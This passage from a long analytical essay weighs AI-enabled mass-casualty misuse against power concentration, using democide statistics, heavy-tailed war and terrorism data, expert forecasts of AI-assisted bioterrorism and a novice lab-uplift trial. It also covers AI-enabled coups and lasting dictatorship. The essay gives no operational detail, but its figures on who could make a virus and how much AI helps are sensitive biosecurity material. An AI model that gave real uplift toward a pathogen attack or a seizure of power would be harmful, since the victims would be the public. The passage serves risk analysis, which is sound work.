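The ratio also depends on which groups count as states. Rummel counts the 3.5 million deaths that Mao's forces caused before 1949 as killings by a government. Counting them as non-state killings would cut the largest ratio from about 260:1 to under 60:1. But an army that controls whole provinces is hardly a small group, so those deaths are little evidence about misuse by many actors. The same is true of many of the deaths caused by rebels in UCDP's figures.

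The balance between killing by states and by non-state actors has been unstable in recent years. In 2022, governments did most of the one-sided killing in Ethiopia and Ukraine. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports around 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025, the most since 1994. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Conflict Trends* attributes the increase mainly to non-state actors in Sudan. The largest armed group there, the Rapid Support Forces, was part of the state's security forces until it went to war with the army in 2023.

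### From past deaths to future danger

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century, and argues that AI could help future ones last much longer. It doesn't conclude that this is the greatest danger, because it considers lasting totalitarianism unlikely. People may be tempted to infer more simply from the death tolls that if governments have killed a hundred times as many people as terrorists have, concentrated power must be the greater danger and spreading AI widely is safer.

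The problem with this inference is that states had the means to kill millions, including armies, prisons, railways and control of the food supply, and non-state attackers didn't. The ratio of state to non-state deaths reflects both intentions and capabilities, and AI could change capabilities without changing intentions. At least one non-state group, Aum Shinrikyo, had the will to kill on that scale. A single non-state attack that killed 100 million people would cut the century's ratio from about 260 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. Estimating how often to expect such an attack requires statistical models of event sizes.

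There have been many trained microbiologists for decades, and the anthrax letters are a rare case in which one of them probably attacked the public. This is some evidence that few people capable of mass murder want to commit it, but it is weaker evidence about the unvetted people to whom AI might give the same skills.

AI could also make states more dangerous than the historical record suggests. Governments that carried out mass killings have needed thousands of people to make arrests, guard camps and shoot victims. Rummel thought one reason democracies rarely murder their citizens is that officials have divided loyalties and might leak the plans. 80,000 Hours warns that autonomous weapons could let one person control entire armies. A ruler with such an army would have much less to fear from officers who refuse orders.

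It isn't clear how many lives human reluctance to kill has saved, though. The worst regimes found enough willing killers, and in Rwanda ordinary people killed their neighbours with machetes. Disloyal enforcers may have done more to end dictatorships than to limit their killing. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell within days. If AI replaced human soldiers, the biggest effect might be to keep regimes in power longer, which would raise the total death toll even if they killed no faster.

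The state totals also don't account for the deaths that governments prevented. Public vaccination campaigns wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, after it had killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than Rummel's revised democide total. Police forces and intelligence agencies also stop some terrorist attacks, which partly explains why the non-state toll is low.

These benefits are a good reason not to treat all state power as dangerous, but they do less to justify unchecked power, because democracies have vaccinated and policed their populations while committing little democide. The relevant comparison for AI may therefore be between governments that courts, voters and rivals can restrain and governments that nobody can restrain, rather than between states and terrorists.

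Harff argues that concentrated power permits mass killing but isn't its root cause. She notes that Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds, while in Sri Lanka, a democracy, between 13,000 and 30,000 people were killed during a rebellion in 1989–90. She attributes the largest tolls on Rummel's list to attempts to remake society according to an ideology. In her statistical model, state failure under an autocracy was three and a half times as likely to lead to genocide or politicide as failure under a democracy, when other risk factors were present. This ratio is much smaller than the ratio of death totals, and it measures how often such killing begins, not how many people die in it. It is still more useful for judging whether a particular concentration of power will lead to mass killing.

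The regimes that account for most of Rummel's total also do not closely resemble some likely abusers of AI. An elected leader or company executive who seized power in a rich country at peace might have no ideology that called for mass murder, and no need to kill many people if surveillance was enough to stop resistance.

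## What heavy-tailed records of wars and terrorist attacks imply

A few events dominate both historical records. Three regimes account for most of the deaths Rummel counted, and the attack on New York in September 2001 killed more than five times as many people as any other terrorist attack from 1968 to 2007. Averages from such records can mislead because they depend heavily on whether the period happened to include one of the largest events.

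### Power laws

Statisticians often describe the sizes of wars and terrorist attacks with a power law. Above some minimum size, the chance that an event kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−a), where a is the tail index. At an index of 1.4, events at least ten times as large are about 25 times as rare (10^1.4), while at an index of 1 they are only ten times as rare. If human heights followed a power law with the same average as they have now, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

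The tail index, a, also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean. Sort events into bands, each covering sizes ten times larger than the band below. Each step up multiplies the deaths per event by 10 and divides the number of events by 10^a. At an index of 1.4, each band adds about 40% as many expected deaths as the one below, so the total converges. At an index of 1, every band adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. The variance depends on squared sizes, which grow a hundredfold from band to band, so it is finite only if the index is above 2.

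The review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that if the index a is above 1, the largest fraction P of events accounts for P^((a − 1)/a) of the expected total.

| Tail index | Mean | Variance | Share of expected deaths from the largest 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | finite | finite | 6% |
| 1.4 | finite | infinite | 27% |
| 1.1 | finite | infinite | 66% |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite | approaches 100% as the record grows |

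The three deadliest of the 219 regimes and groups Rummel studied, about 1.4% of the total, caused 70% of the deaths. That is close to the share an index of 1.1 implies, but three regimes are far too few to establish an index.

### Terrorist attacks

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, used a database of attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006. The 9,101 deadly attacks in it killed 4.35 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths fitted a power law with a tail index of 1.38. (The paper gives 2.38, the exponent of the probability density, which is always higher by 1.) So the number of deaths per attack seems to have a finite mean and an infinite variance. The pattern held for different weapons and for both richer and poorer countries. Clauset and colleagues concluded that the attack of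 11 September 2001 was not a statistical outlier, because it fits the same curve as ordinary bombings.

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely it was that an attack would be as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack. The largest one left was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. They then drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the upper tail of each, and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would kill 2,749 people or more.

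| Assumed shape of the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The stretched exponential and the log-normal are also heavy-tailed, but their tails eventually fall faster than any power law. The earlier paper had rejected a log-normal, but Clauset and Woodard found that the data were not enough to distinguish the three distributions.

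The estimates differ by a factor of three at 2,749 deaths, and the gap widens for larger attacks. A power law with an index of 1.4 implies that an attack killing 10 million people would happen about once in 11 million years at the 1968–2007 rate, and the other two curves imply that it would be rarer still. But the record consists mostly of bombings, shootings and fires, and deaths from a pathogen that spreads from person to person could follow a completely different curve.

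The tail index depends on which attacks an analyst includes. For international attacks, where attacker and target came from different countries, Clauset and Woodard found an index of 0.93, which implies an infinite mean. They also assume that attacks are independent draws from an unchanging process, though they concede that it would be foolish to believe this in a very strong sense. Paddock (2013, *Editorial*) reports that statisticians who discussed the paper questioned the same assumption.

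Clauset and Woodard also forecast a 19–46% chance of another attack on the scale of 2001 between 2012 and 2021, if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year. No such attack happened. A decade without one had an 81% chance under the lower figure and a 54% chance under the higher one. The outcome was therefore only 1.5 times as likely under the lower figure, which makes it weak evidence for that figure.

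### Deaths in war

Wars have an even heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. The data include violence against citizens by the bloodiest dictatorships, such as Stalin's and Mao's, so they are relevant to abuse by a powerful few as well as to war. After scaling each death toll to the world population of 2015, Cirillo and Taleb found a tail index of about 0.63. Taken literally, this implies an infinite expected number of deaths per conflict, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than are alive.

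They dealt with this by transforming the data. If H is the world population (7.2 billion) and L is the smallest toll in the analysis, they replace each toll Y with:

L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L))

This transformation hardly changes the tolls of ordinary wars, but it stretches the top of the scale so that a toll of H becomes infinite. The worst conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed 19% of the people then alive, which the formula turns into 21%. A toll of 99% of humanity would become 4.6 times the world population. They fit a standard heavy-tailed curve to the stretched data, then reverse the transformation to get the mean on the real scale, where it must be finite.

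They call the result the shadow mean. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people after scaling, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. With other minimum death tolls, the shadow mean is 1.85 to 2.9 times the recorded average.

To see why a recorded average tends to be too low, suppose each war has a 1% chance of killing a billion people and otherwise kills a million. The true mean is about 11 million deaths per war. But about 60% of records of 50 wars would include no billion-death war, and their average would be just 1 million. The rest would have averages of about 21 million or more. These errors would cancel out over many histories, but we have only one, and its average is more likely to be too low than too high.

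The data are poor, as Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge. One rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, and they think the real number could be a tenth of that. To test whether such errors matter, they randomly removed up to 10% of the larger conflicts, and the index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of trials. This is good evidence that the tail is very heavy within the range of past wars, but much weaker evidence about wars that would kill half of humanity, because none has come close.

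### Whether the risk of war has fallen

Large wars between states have been less frequent since the Second World War. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, counts 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths from 1823 to 1939, and five from 1940 to 2003. He simulates histories with constant risk by keeping the dates of all 95 wars in his data and drawing each war's size at random from the record. About 62% of these histories contain a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The post-war pattern would have to continue for roughly another century before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

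In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb describes the apparent drop in violence after 1945 as a natural optical illusion that follows an extreme event. He is mainly criticizing Steven Pinker, a psychologist whose 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* argues that violence has declined. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier article by Taleb, Pinker says the long peace is a fact about the past and that he never claimed major war had become impossible. He also thinks luck is an unlikely explanation, because so much else changed at the same time. Developed countries cut conscription and spent less of their income on their armed forces, states almost stopped conquering territory, and governments of developed countries no longer seriously considered fighting one another. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has weakened the point about conquest, but a war between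 France and Germany still looks far less likely than it did in 1930.

The economist Michael Spagat defends Pinker in Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015). He objects that Cirillo and Taleb treat Roman legions, Mongol horsemen and nuclear weapons as products of one unchanging process, and that they would give up this assumption only after centuries of new evidence. Cirillo and Taleb say they do not assume a single process behind all wars, but they fit one curve to all of them, so a fall in the risk since 1945 would barely affect their estimate.

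Spagat imagines that in 1945 the rate of wars with over 10 million deaths fell from one every 100 years to one every 500. The chance of eighty years without such a war is 45% at the old rate and 85% at the new one, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 1945 should now put about 65% on the lower one. The eighty years are therefore some evidence that the rate fell, though weaker than the evidence Pinker gives about how governments have changed. Cirillo's claim in *Forecasting* (2020) that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically is a little too strong.

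Much the same is true of both AI risks. Eighty years without a disaster is strong evidence that it doesn't strike every ten years on average, but a disaster that strikes every 200 years on average would have a 67% chance of not occurring in that time. So we can't infer that the expected harm is low from the absence of an engineered pandemic, or from the survival of most rich democracies since 1945. AI may also have changed the risks recently, in which case we can learn little about the present from most of those years.

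Pinker agrees with Taleb that nobody can summarise the damage from all future conflict in a single expected value, because the chance of war could have fallen while the worst possible war became more destructive.

### The largest possible event

When the tail index is below 1, the expected harm depends heavily on the largest event that an analyst allows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that attacks by small groups have an index of 1.4 and mass killings by rulers have an index of 0.6. Both kill at least 1,000 people, and there are 50 attacks for every mass killing. If we put a cap on the toll of any one event, the expected deaths are:

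| Largest possible toll | 50 attacks | One mass killing by rulers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 167,000 | 38,000 |
| 100 million | 174,000 | 249,000 |
| 8 billion | 175,000 | 1.4 million |

Attacks are a larger risk than mass killings by rulers if the cap is below about 40 million, and a smaller one if it is above that. We could not determine the cap from any historical record, because the events that matter most have never happened.

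The conclusion is just as sensitive to the index for attacks, which was estimated from attacks carried out mostly with bombs and guns. If AI-designed pathogens lowered it to 0.6, attacks would cause 50 times as many expected deaths as mass killings, whatever the cap. People who disagree about whether small groups could start a global pandemic will therefore rank the two risks in opposite orders, even if they use the same historical data.

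Knowing how events grow can help in choosing a cap. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines yearly battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008. It finds that civil wars tend to become less intense once they are very large, while wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation. This suggests a lower cap for a seizure of power that leads to civil war than for one that leads to war between great powers. Because the study counts only battle deaths, it provides little evidence about a regime that kills people who can't fight back.

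### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman examined what happens when nobody can justify a cap in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He starts from the fact that we must estimate a risk's parameters from limited data. Even if damage follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails, we don't know the true standard deviation, and it might be much larger than past data suggest. Averaging over the possible values produces a distribution with a fat tail.

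The argument also depends on the assumption that losses grow without limit as society approaches ruin. If each step towards ruin is half as likely as the one before but three times as bad, each step adds one and a half times as much expected loss as the last, and the total is infinite. This result, called the dismal theorem, implies that a society should give up almost anything to make the catastrophe slightly less likely.

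Expected deaths among people alive today can't be infinite, because there are only about 8 billion of us. The theorem becomes relevant to AI if an analyst sets no limit on how bad the worst outcome could be, perhaps by counting everyone who would never be born after human extinction, or everyone who would live under a dictatorship that never ended. An analyst who does this can get an infinite expected loss from either misuse by many actors or abuse by a powerful few.

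Nordhaus, another economist who works on climate change, agrees that fat tails combined with unlimited exposure imply an infinite expected loss, but he objects to the spending this would require. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he showed that the theorem implies the world should spend $10 trillion to prevent a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. At the time, the world was spending perhaps $4 million a year to find and track dangerous asteroids. This doesn't refute the theorem, since people may well spend too little on asteroids. But a society that accepted the argument for asteroids would also have to accept it for engineered pandemics, permanent dictatorship and every other remote catastrophe with unlimited losses, and it couldn't spend almost everything it has on each.

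Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. The basic idea, that the worst outcomes deserve weight even when we can't estimate their probability well, seems right, but it doesn't help rank the two AI risks. If the expected loss from each is infinite, neither loss is larger, even if one risk is a thousand times as likely as the other.

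## Forecasts of AI-assisted bioterrorism

No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic on the scale of COVID-19, so researchers can't estimate the probability of such an attack from past cases. They have instead asked experts and forecasters for their judgment, built a model that draws on the answers, and run an experiment to test whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory.

### Surveys of experts and forecasters

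In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) and 80 experts traded arguments about threats to humanity. Fourteen of the experts specialised in biological risk. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports what these specialists and the superforecasters thought about engineered pathogens. The median probabilities, for the period to 2100, were:

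| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10% |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The groups' forecasts differed by a factor of less than three for the mildest outcome and by a factor of 100 for extinction, the outcome for which past epidemics provide the least evidence.

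The experts' figure for extinction deserves little weight. Only seven of them completed the final survey, and the institute had recruited some participants because they worked on existential risk. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050, which is hard to reconcile with a 1% chance that a pathogen wipes out humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or may have been thinking of routes to extinction that the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself.

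The superforecasters expected 0.15 attacks of that size by states before 2050 and 0.038 by non-state actors. That is about four times as many by states, although people usually discuss such attacks as a terrorist threat.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Respondents then estimated that probability again under 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a given level of capability by early 2026.

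The median expert put the risk at 0.3% before assuming anything about AI. That estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The results for the generalists were similar, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

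AI met this condition within months. The respondents gave their answers between December 2024 and February 2025, TIME reports, and in April 2025 the research nonprofit SecureBio announced that leading models could match expert virologists on the test. OpenAI's o3 matched the top team, which most respondents had not expected until after 2030. By the following winter, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* described expert-level results on the test from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models.

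The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could reflect forecasters' general expectations about AI as well as the danger of a model that is good at virology questions. A forecaster who imagines AI passing the test by early 2026 may also conclude that AI is improving much faster than expected, and raise the estimate for that reason. The forecasts therefore don't establish that the risk is now 1.5% a year.

Some months after SecureBio published its result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The comparison with the earlier survey is loose because the respondents and the question were different. But if forecasters had responded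 to SecureBio's result as the earlier group said they would, the median should have been much closer to 1.5%.

The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Parry and colleagues also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, so part of the 0.3% reflects accidents rather than misuse.

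Williams and colleagues also asked experts how much precautions would help. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted two measures. The first was to keep the weights of frontier models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The second was to legally require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

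Keeping model weights closed would leave the strongest models under the control of the companies that built them, and the forecasts don't cover what those companies or their governments might do. If DNA screening accounts for most of the forecast fall in risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a society could get most of the protection without concentrating control of AI.

### From test results to expected deaths

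Estimating harm takes more than the probability of an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a model that converts the results of AI tests into expected deaths. Righetti, who also worked on the survey, wrote the paper for GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance.

The model covers attacks in which "lone wolves", meaning one to five people not acting for a state or terrorist organisation, use a contagious virus that kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out states, groups as large as Aum Shinrikyo, and weapons such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person. Righetti therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

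Righetti compares the present with a future in which AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it must enable an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. A panel of experts must also judge that AI can help people produce satisfactory plans for an attack. The main inputs are below, with arrows where AI changes them.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Other science graduates | Everyone else with enough money |
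|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a working laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also get materials and avoid being stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's summary labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the totals fit better if it is the share who succeed.)

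For science graduates with AI, 20 million × 11% × 33% gives about 730,000 people able to carry out an attack. If 0.06 per million of them try each year, there are about 0.044 attacks a year. Righetti assumes that one release in five becomes an epidemic, so this group adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk. The same calculation for all three groups gives a yearly risk of about 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it. Righetti's own results, 0.15% and 1.0%, don't match these exactly because they come from simulations that draw each input from a range.

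PhDs account for about 70% of the risk without AI, but other science graduates account for over 60% of it with AI, because there are so many of them. Part of the increase in risk comes from an assumption that people without PhDs become twice as likely to try. If their willingness stayed the same, the total risk with AI would be about 0.8% instead of 1.4%.

Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year from bioterrorism without AI and 14,000 with it, an increase of 12,000. By comparison, terrorism of every kind has killed roughly 10,000 people a year since 1970. If AI could also help attackers identify new viruses that could cause an epidemic, the estimate rises to 50,000.

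GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a web page summarising the work, gives different figures. On that page, the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, which it equates to about 10,000 expected deaths. The page is undated, so it is unclear which figures are newer. The difference matters little, since Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%.

Dividing the added deaths by the added probability gives the deaths that each version implies per epidemic:

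- Full report: 12,000 / 0.85% = about 1.4 million
- Web summary: 10,000 / 0.5% = 2 million

(If the web summary's 10,000 is the total rather than the increase, its figure falls to about 1.7 million.) But the full report lists 2.5 million deaths per epidemic among its inputs. Most likely, the 2.5 million is an average pulled up by the worst epidemics, while the 14,000 is the simulations' median.

If so, 14,000 understates the expected harm. Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths with AI is 1,200 to 305,000. A log-normal distribution with roughly that range has an average of 60,000 to 80,000, which is much closer than 14,000 is to the 100,000 deaths a year that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses in weighing the release of open-weight models.

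Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The medians were 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, or 2,000 and 8,000 deaths. The reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis, so their estimates support the model less than independent ones would. The model also draws on the survey by Williams and colleagues, so the similar increases in the two (fivefold in the survey and about sevenfold in the model) are not independent evidence.

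### An experiment with beginners

An experiment can test Righetti's condition about science graduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far. Righetti was one of its senior authors. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. Each person worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions turned off.

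The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The difference in growing human cells came closest to significance, with 69% succeeding in the AI group and 55% in the internet group. The AI users also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

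So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks after the fact, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI makes success less likely.

The trial is more informative about Righetti's threshold, which requires a gain of 10 percentage points. The AI group did 1.4 points worse on the main measure, with a rough 95% interval from 10 points worse to 7 points better. The tasks differed from making influenza, and the trial lasted two months, while Righetti's test would last three. Still, AI systems from mid-2025 probably did not meet the condition under which the model predicts 14,000 deaths a year.

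One of those models was o3, which had matched expert virologists on the written test and so met the survey's condition for a fivefold increase. It made no detectable difference to how many beginners finished the central tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. The written test measures how well a model answers questions framed by experts, which is a poor guide to what a beginner can do with the model.

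Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Before the results came out, the median respondent in Parry and colleagues' study predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

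The small change is reasonable, because the trial leaves out much of what determines the risk. Its tasks were easier than a real attack because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed. Other features could make the trial understate the danger. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and nobody could study the tasks outside the sessions. A determined attacker could spend longer and learn to use the models better. The trial also provides no evidence about how much AI helps people who already have a PhD, who account for most of the risk in Righetti's figures for a world without AI.

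The models are also more than a year old. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected only 7% of people using AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But forecasters had also expected that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. If a new trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median respondent would put the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.7%.

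AI developers give a more worrying account of their own models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 and later models with stronger protections. Amodei also thinks that models without safeguards may be close to being able to guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

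A doubling is compatible with Hong and colleagues' combined estimate, but a tripling is above its upper limit. The figures being compared may not measure the same thing. Hong and colleagues note that most public studies with human participants had tested planning on paper, and that the few studies of laboratory work had been short or had involved at most ten people. A company deciding whether to add safeguards also has good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, so its assessment can justify the precaution without being a good estimate of how many more attacks would succeed.

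### Whether people who could attack would want to

All of these estimates depend on how many people would use the ability if they had it. Amodei suggests that ability and motive may currently be negatively correlated. Someone who can make a dangerous virus has probably spent years in training and has a promising career to lose, while a disturbed person who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill or discipline. He fears AI will break this correlation by giving the disturbed person the trained person's abilities.

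By contrast, in Righetti's figures, PhDs without AI are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates without it, and with AI they are five times as likely. The two views may be compatible. People rarely begin projects they don't know how to carry out, so a low rate of attempts among people without PhDs might reflect their lack of skill. AI would then raise their rate of attempts as well as their chance of success, and the doubling of that rate in Righetti's figures might be too small. If everyone in the model were as willing to try as the PhDs, the risk with AI would be about 8% a year instead of 1.4%.

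Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that people may not want to use a model for a biological attack even if it could help them. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and offers little to someone with fantasies of armed combat. It could also take months, even with AI's help, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. Several forecasters in the 2022 tournament similarly couldn't see why a government or terrorist group would choose a weapon that is difficult to make and impossible to aim when guns, bombs and poisons are available. Others replied that an indiscriminate weapon might appeal to a group that wanted to deter its enemies, or to one that wanted to kill everyone.

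Amodei thinks a lack of motive offers little protection. The motives of disturbed people can change for no apparent reason, and ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of September 2001 have been willing to prepare for a long time. As biology advances, attackers may also be able to target people of a particular ancestry, which would create a new motive. He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as many people are able to carry one out, but he sees a serious risk once millions have had that ability for a few years. Even so, he worries more about powerful actors using AI to seize power.

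He also argues that the motive has to appear only once, but expected deaths depend on how often attacks happen. The 14,000 deaths a year would fall to about 1,400 if people were a tenth as willing to try as Righetti assumes, and rise to close to 140,000 if they were ten times as willing.

Drawing on past bomb plots and biological crimes, surveys and studies of dieting, Righetti estimates that among people who put a month into such a project, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. AI would therefore have to make the work much quicker to help the typical would-be attacker. In the trial, about 95% of participants didn't finish the central tasks in 39 four-hour sessions, about a month of full-time work, even with the materials provided.

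There is less evidence on willingness. If Righetti's rates apply to everyone in each group, two or three people a year already spend at least a month trying to make a virus for an attack, and nearly all of them fail. Publicly known attempts are much rarer. Either most failures go unnoticed or the rates are too high, and Righetti notes that national security agencies may have private data on this.

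## Estimates of AI-enabled coups and lasting dictatorship

Few people have tried to estimate the chance that a ruler will use AI to take power and keep it, though forecasters can estimate how likely an epidemic is to kill 100,000 people in a given year. The best-known figures for AI-enabled takeovers are individual guesses, and the oldest was hardly about AI.

### Caplan's 5%

In a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more.

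He argued that past totalitarian regimes were extremely stable while their leaders stayed committed, and softened only when new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth. Those leaders had lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from other countries and eventually becomes too weak to resist them. A totalitarian world government wouldn't face this dilemma, because there would be no other countries to compare it with or to threaten it.

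Caplan thought that better surveillance of the public would do little to make totalitarianism last, because the main threat to such a regime comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worried more about brain scans or genetic tests that could expose these sceptics, and about life extension, which might have kept Stalin in power to this day. If he is right, AI that watches citizens matters less than AI that vets officials, replaces them, or carries on a dictator's policies after the dictator dies.

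He also said how his estimate would change under various conditions:

| Condition | Chance of lasting world totalitarianism |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening is cheap, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

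These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. But a 50% chance of the world becoming one country would alone make the total risk at least 12.5%. A total of 5% allows at most a 20% chance of a single country. He may have been imagining a world government that left its members nominally independent, as the European Union does. Caplan presents the 5% as a rough guess, and it is best treated as one.

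His main fear was that people would bring the danger about while trying to prevent other catastrophes. Terrorism, pandemics or environmental damage might persuade countries to unite, and a world government that began as a democracy could later turn totalitarian. By his figures, a safety measure that made a single world state one percentage point more likely, and a world with as many countries as now one point less likely, would add about a quarter of a point to the risk of lasting totalitarianism. He accepts that this risk would be worth taking if humanity were otherwise doomed, but thinks people tend to exaggerate such dangers. He doesn't estimate how much safer unification would make the world, so his figures aren't enough to tell when it would be a mistake. In a post on Econlib (2008), he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

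In a 2006 paper, Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its discoverer could exploit it. Very little of his 5% estimate therefore comes from this scenario, which is the one that most worries later writers.

### Clare's calculation

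Stephen Clare's 2024 article on stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours treats AI as central to the risk. He writes that for totalitarianism to ruin humanity's future, a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate at least a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. He first estimated the chance of this at about 1 in 30,000, but the article now gives about 1 in 330 over roughly the next century.

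| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Someone invents an AI system that gives whoever controls it a decisive edge: 10% | Technology makes entrenchment possible: 25% |
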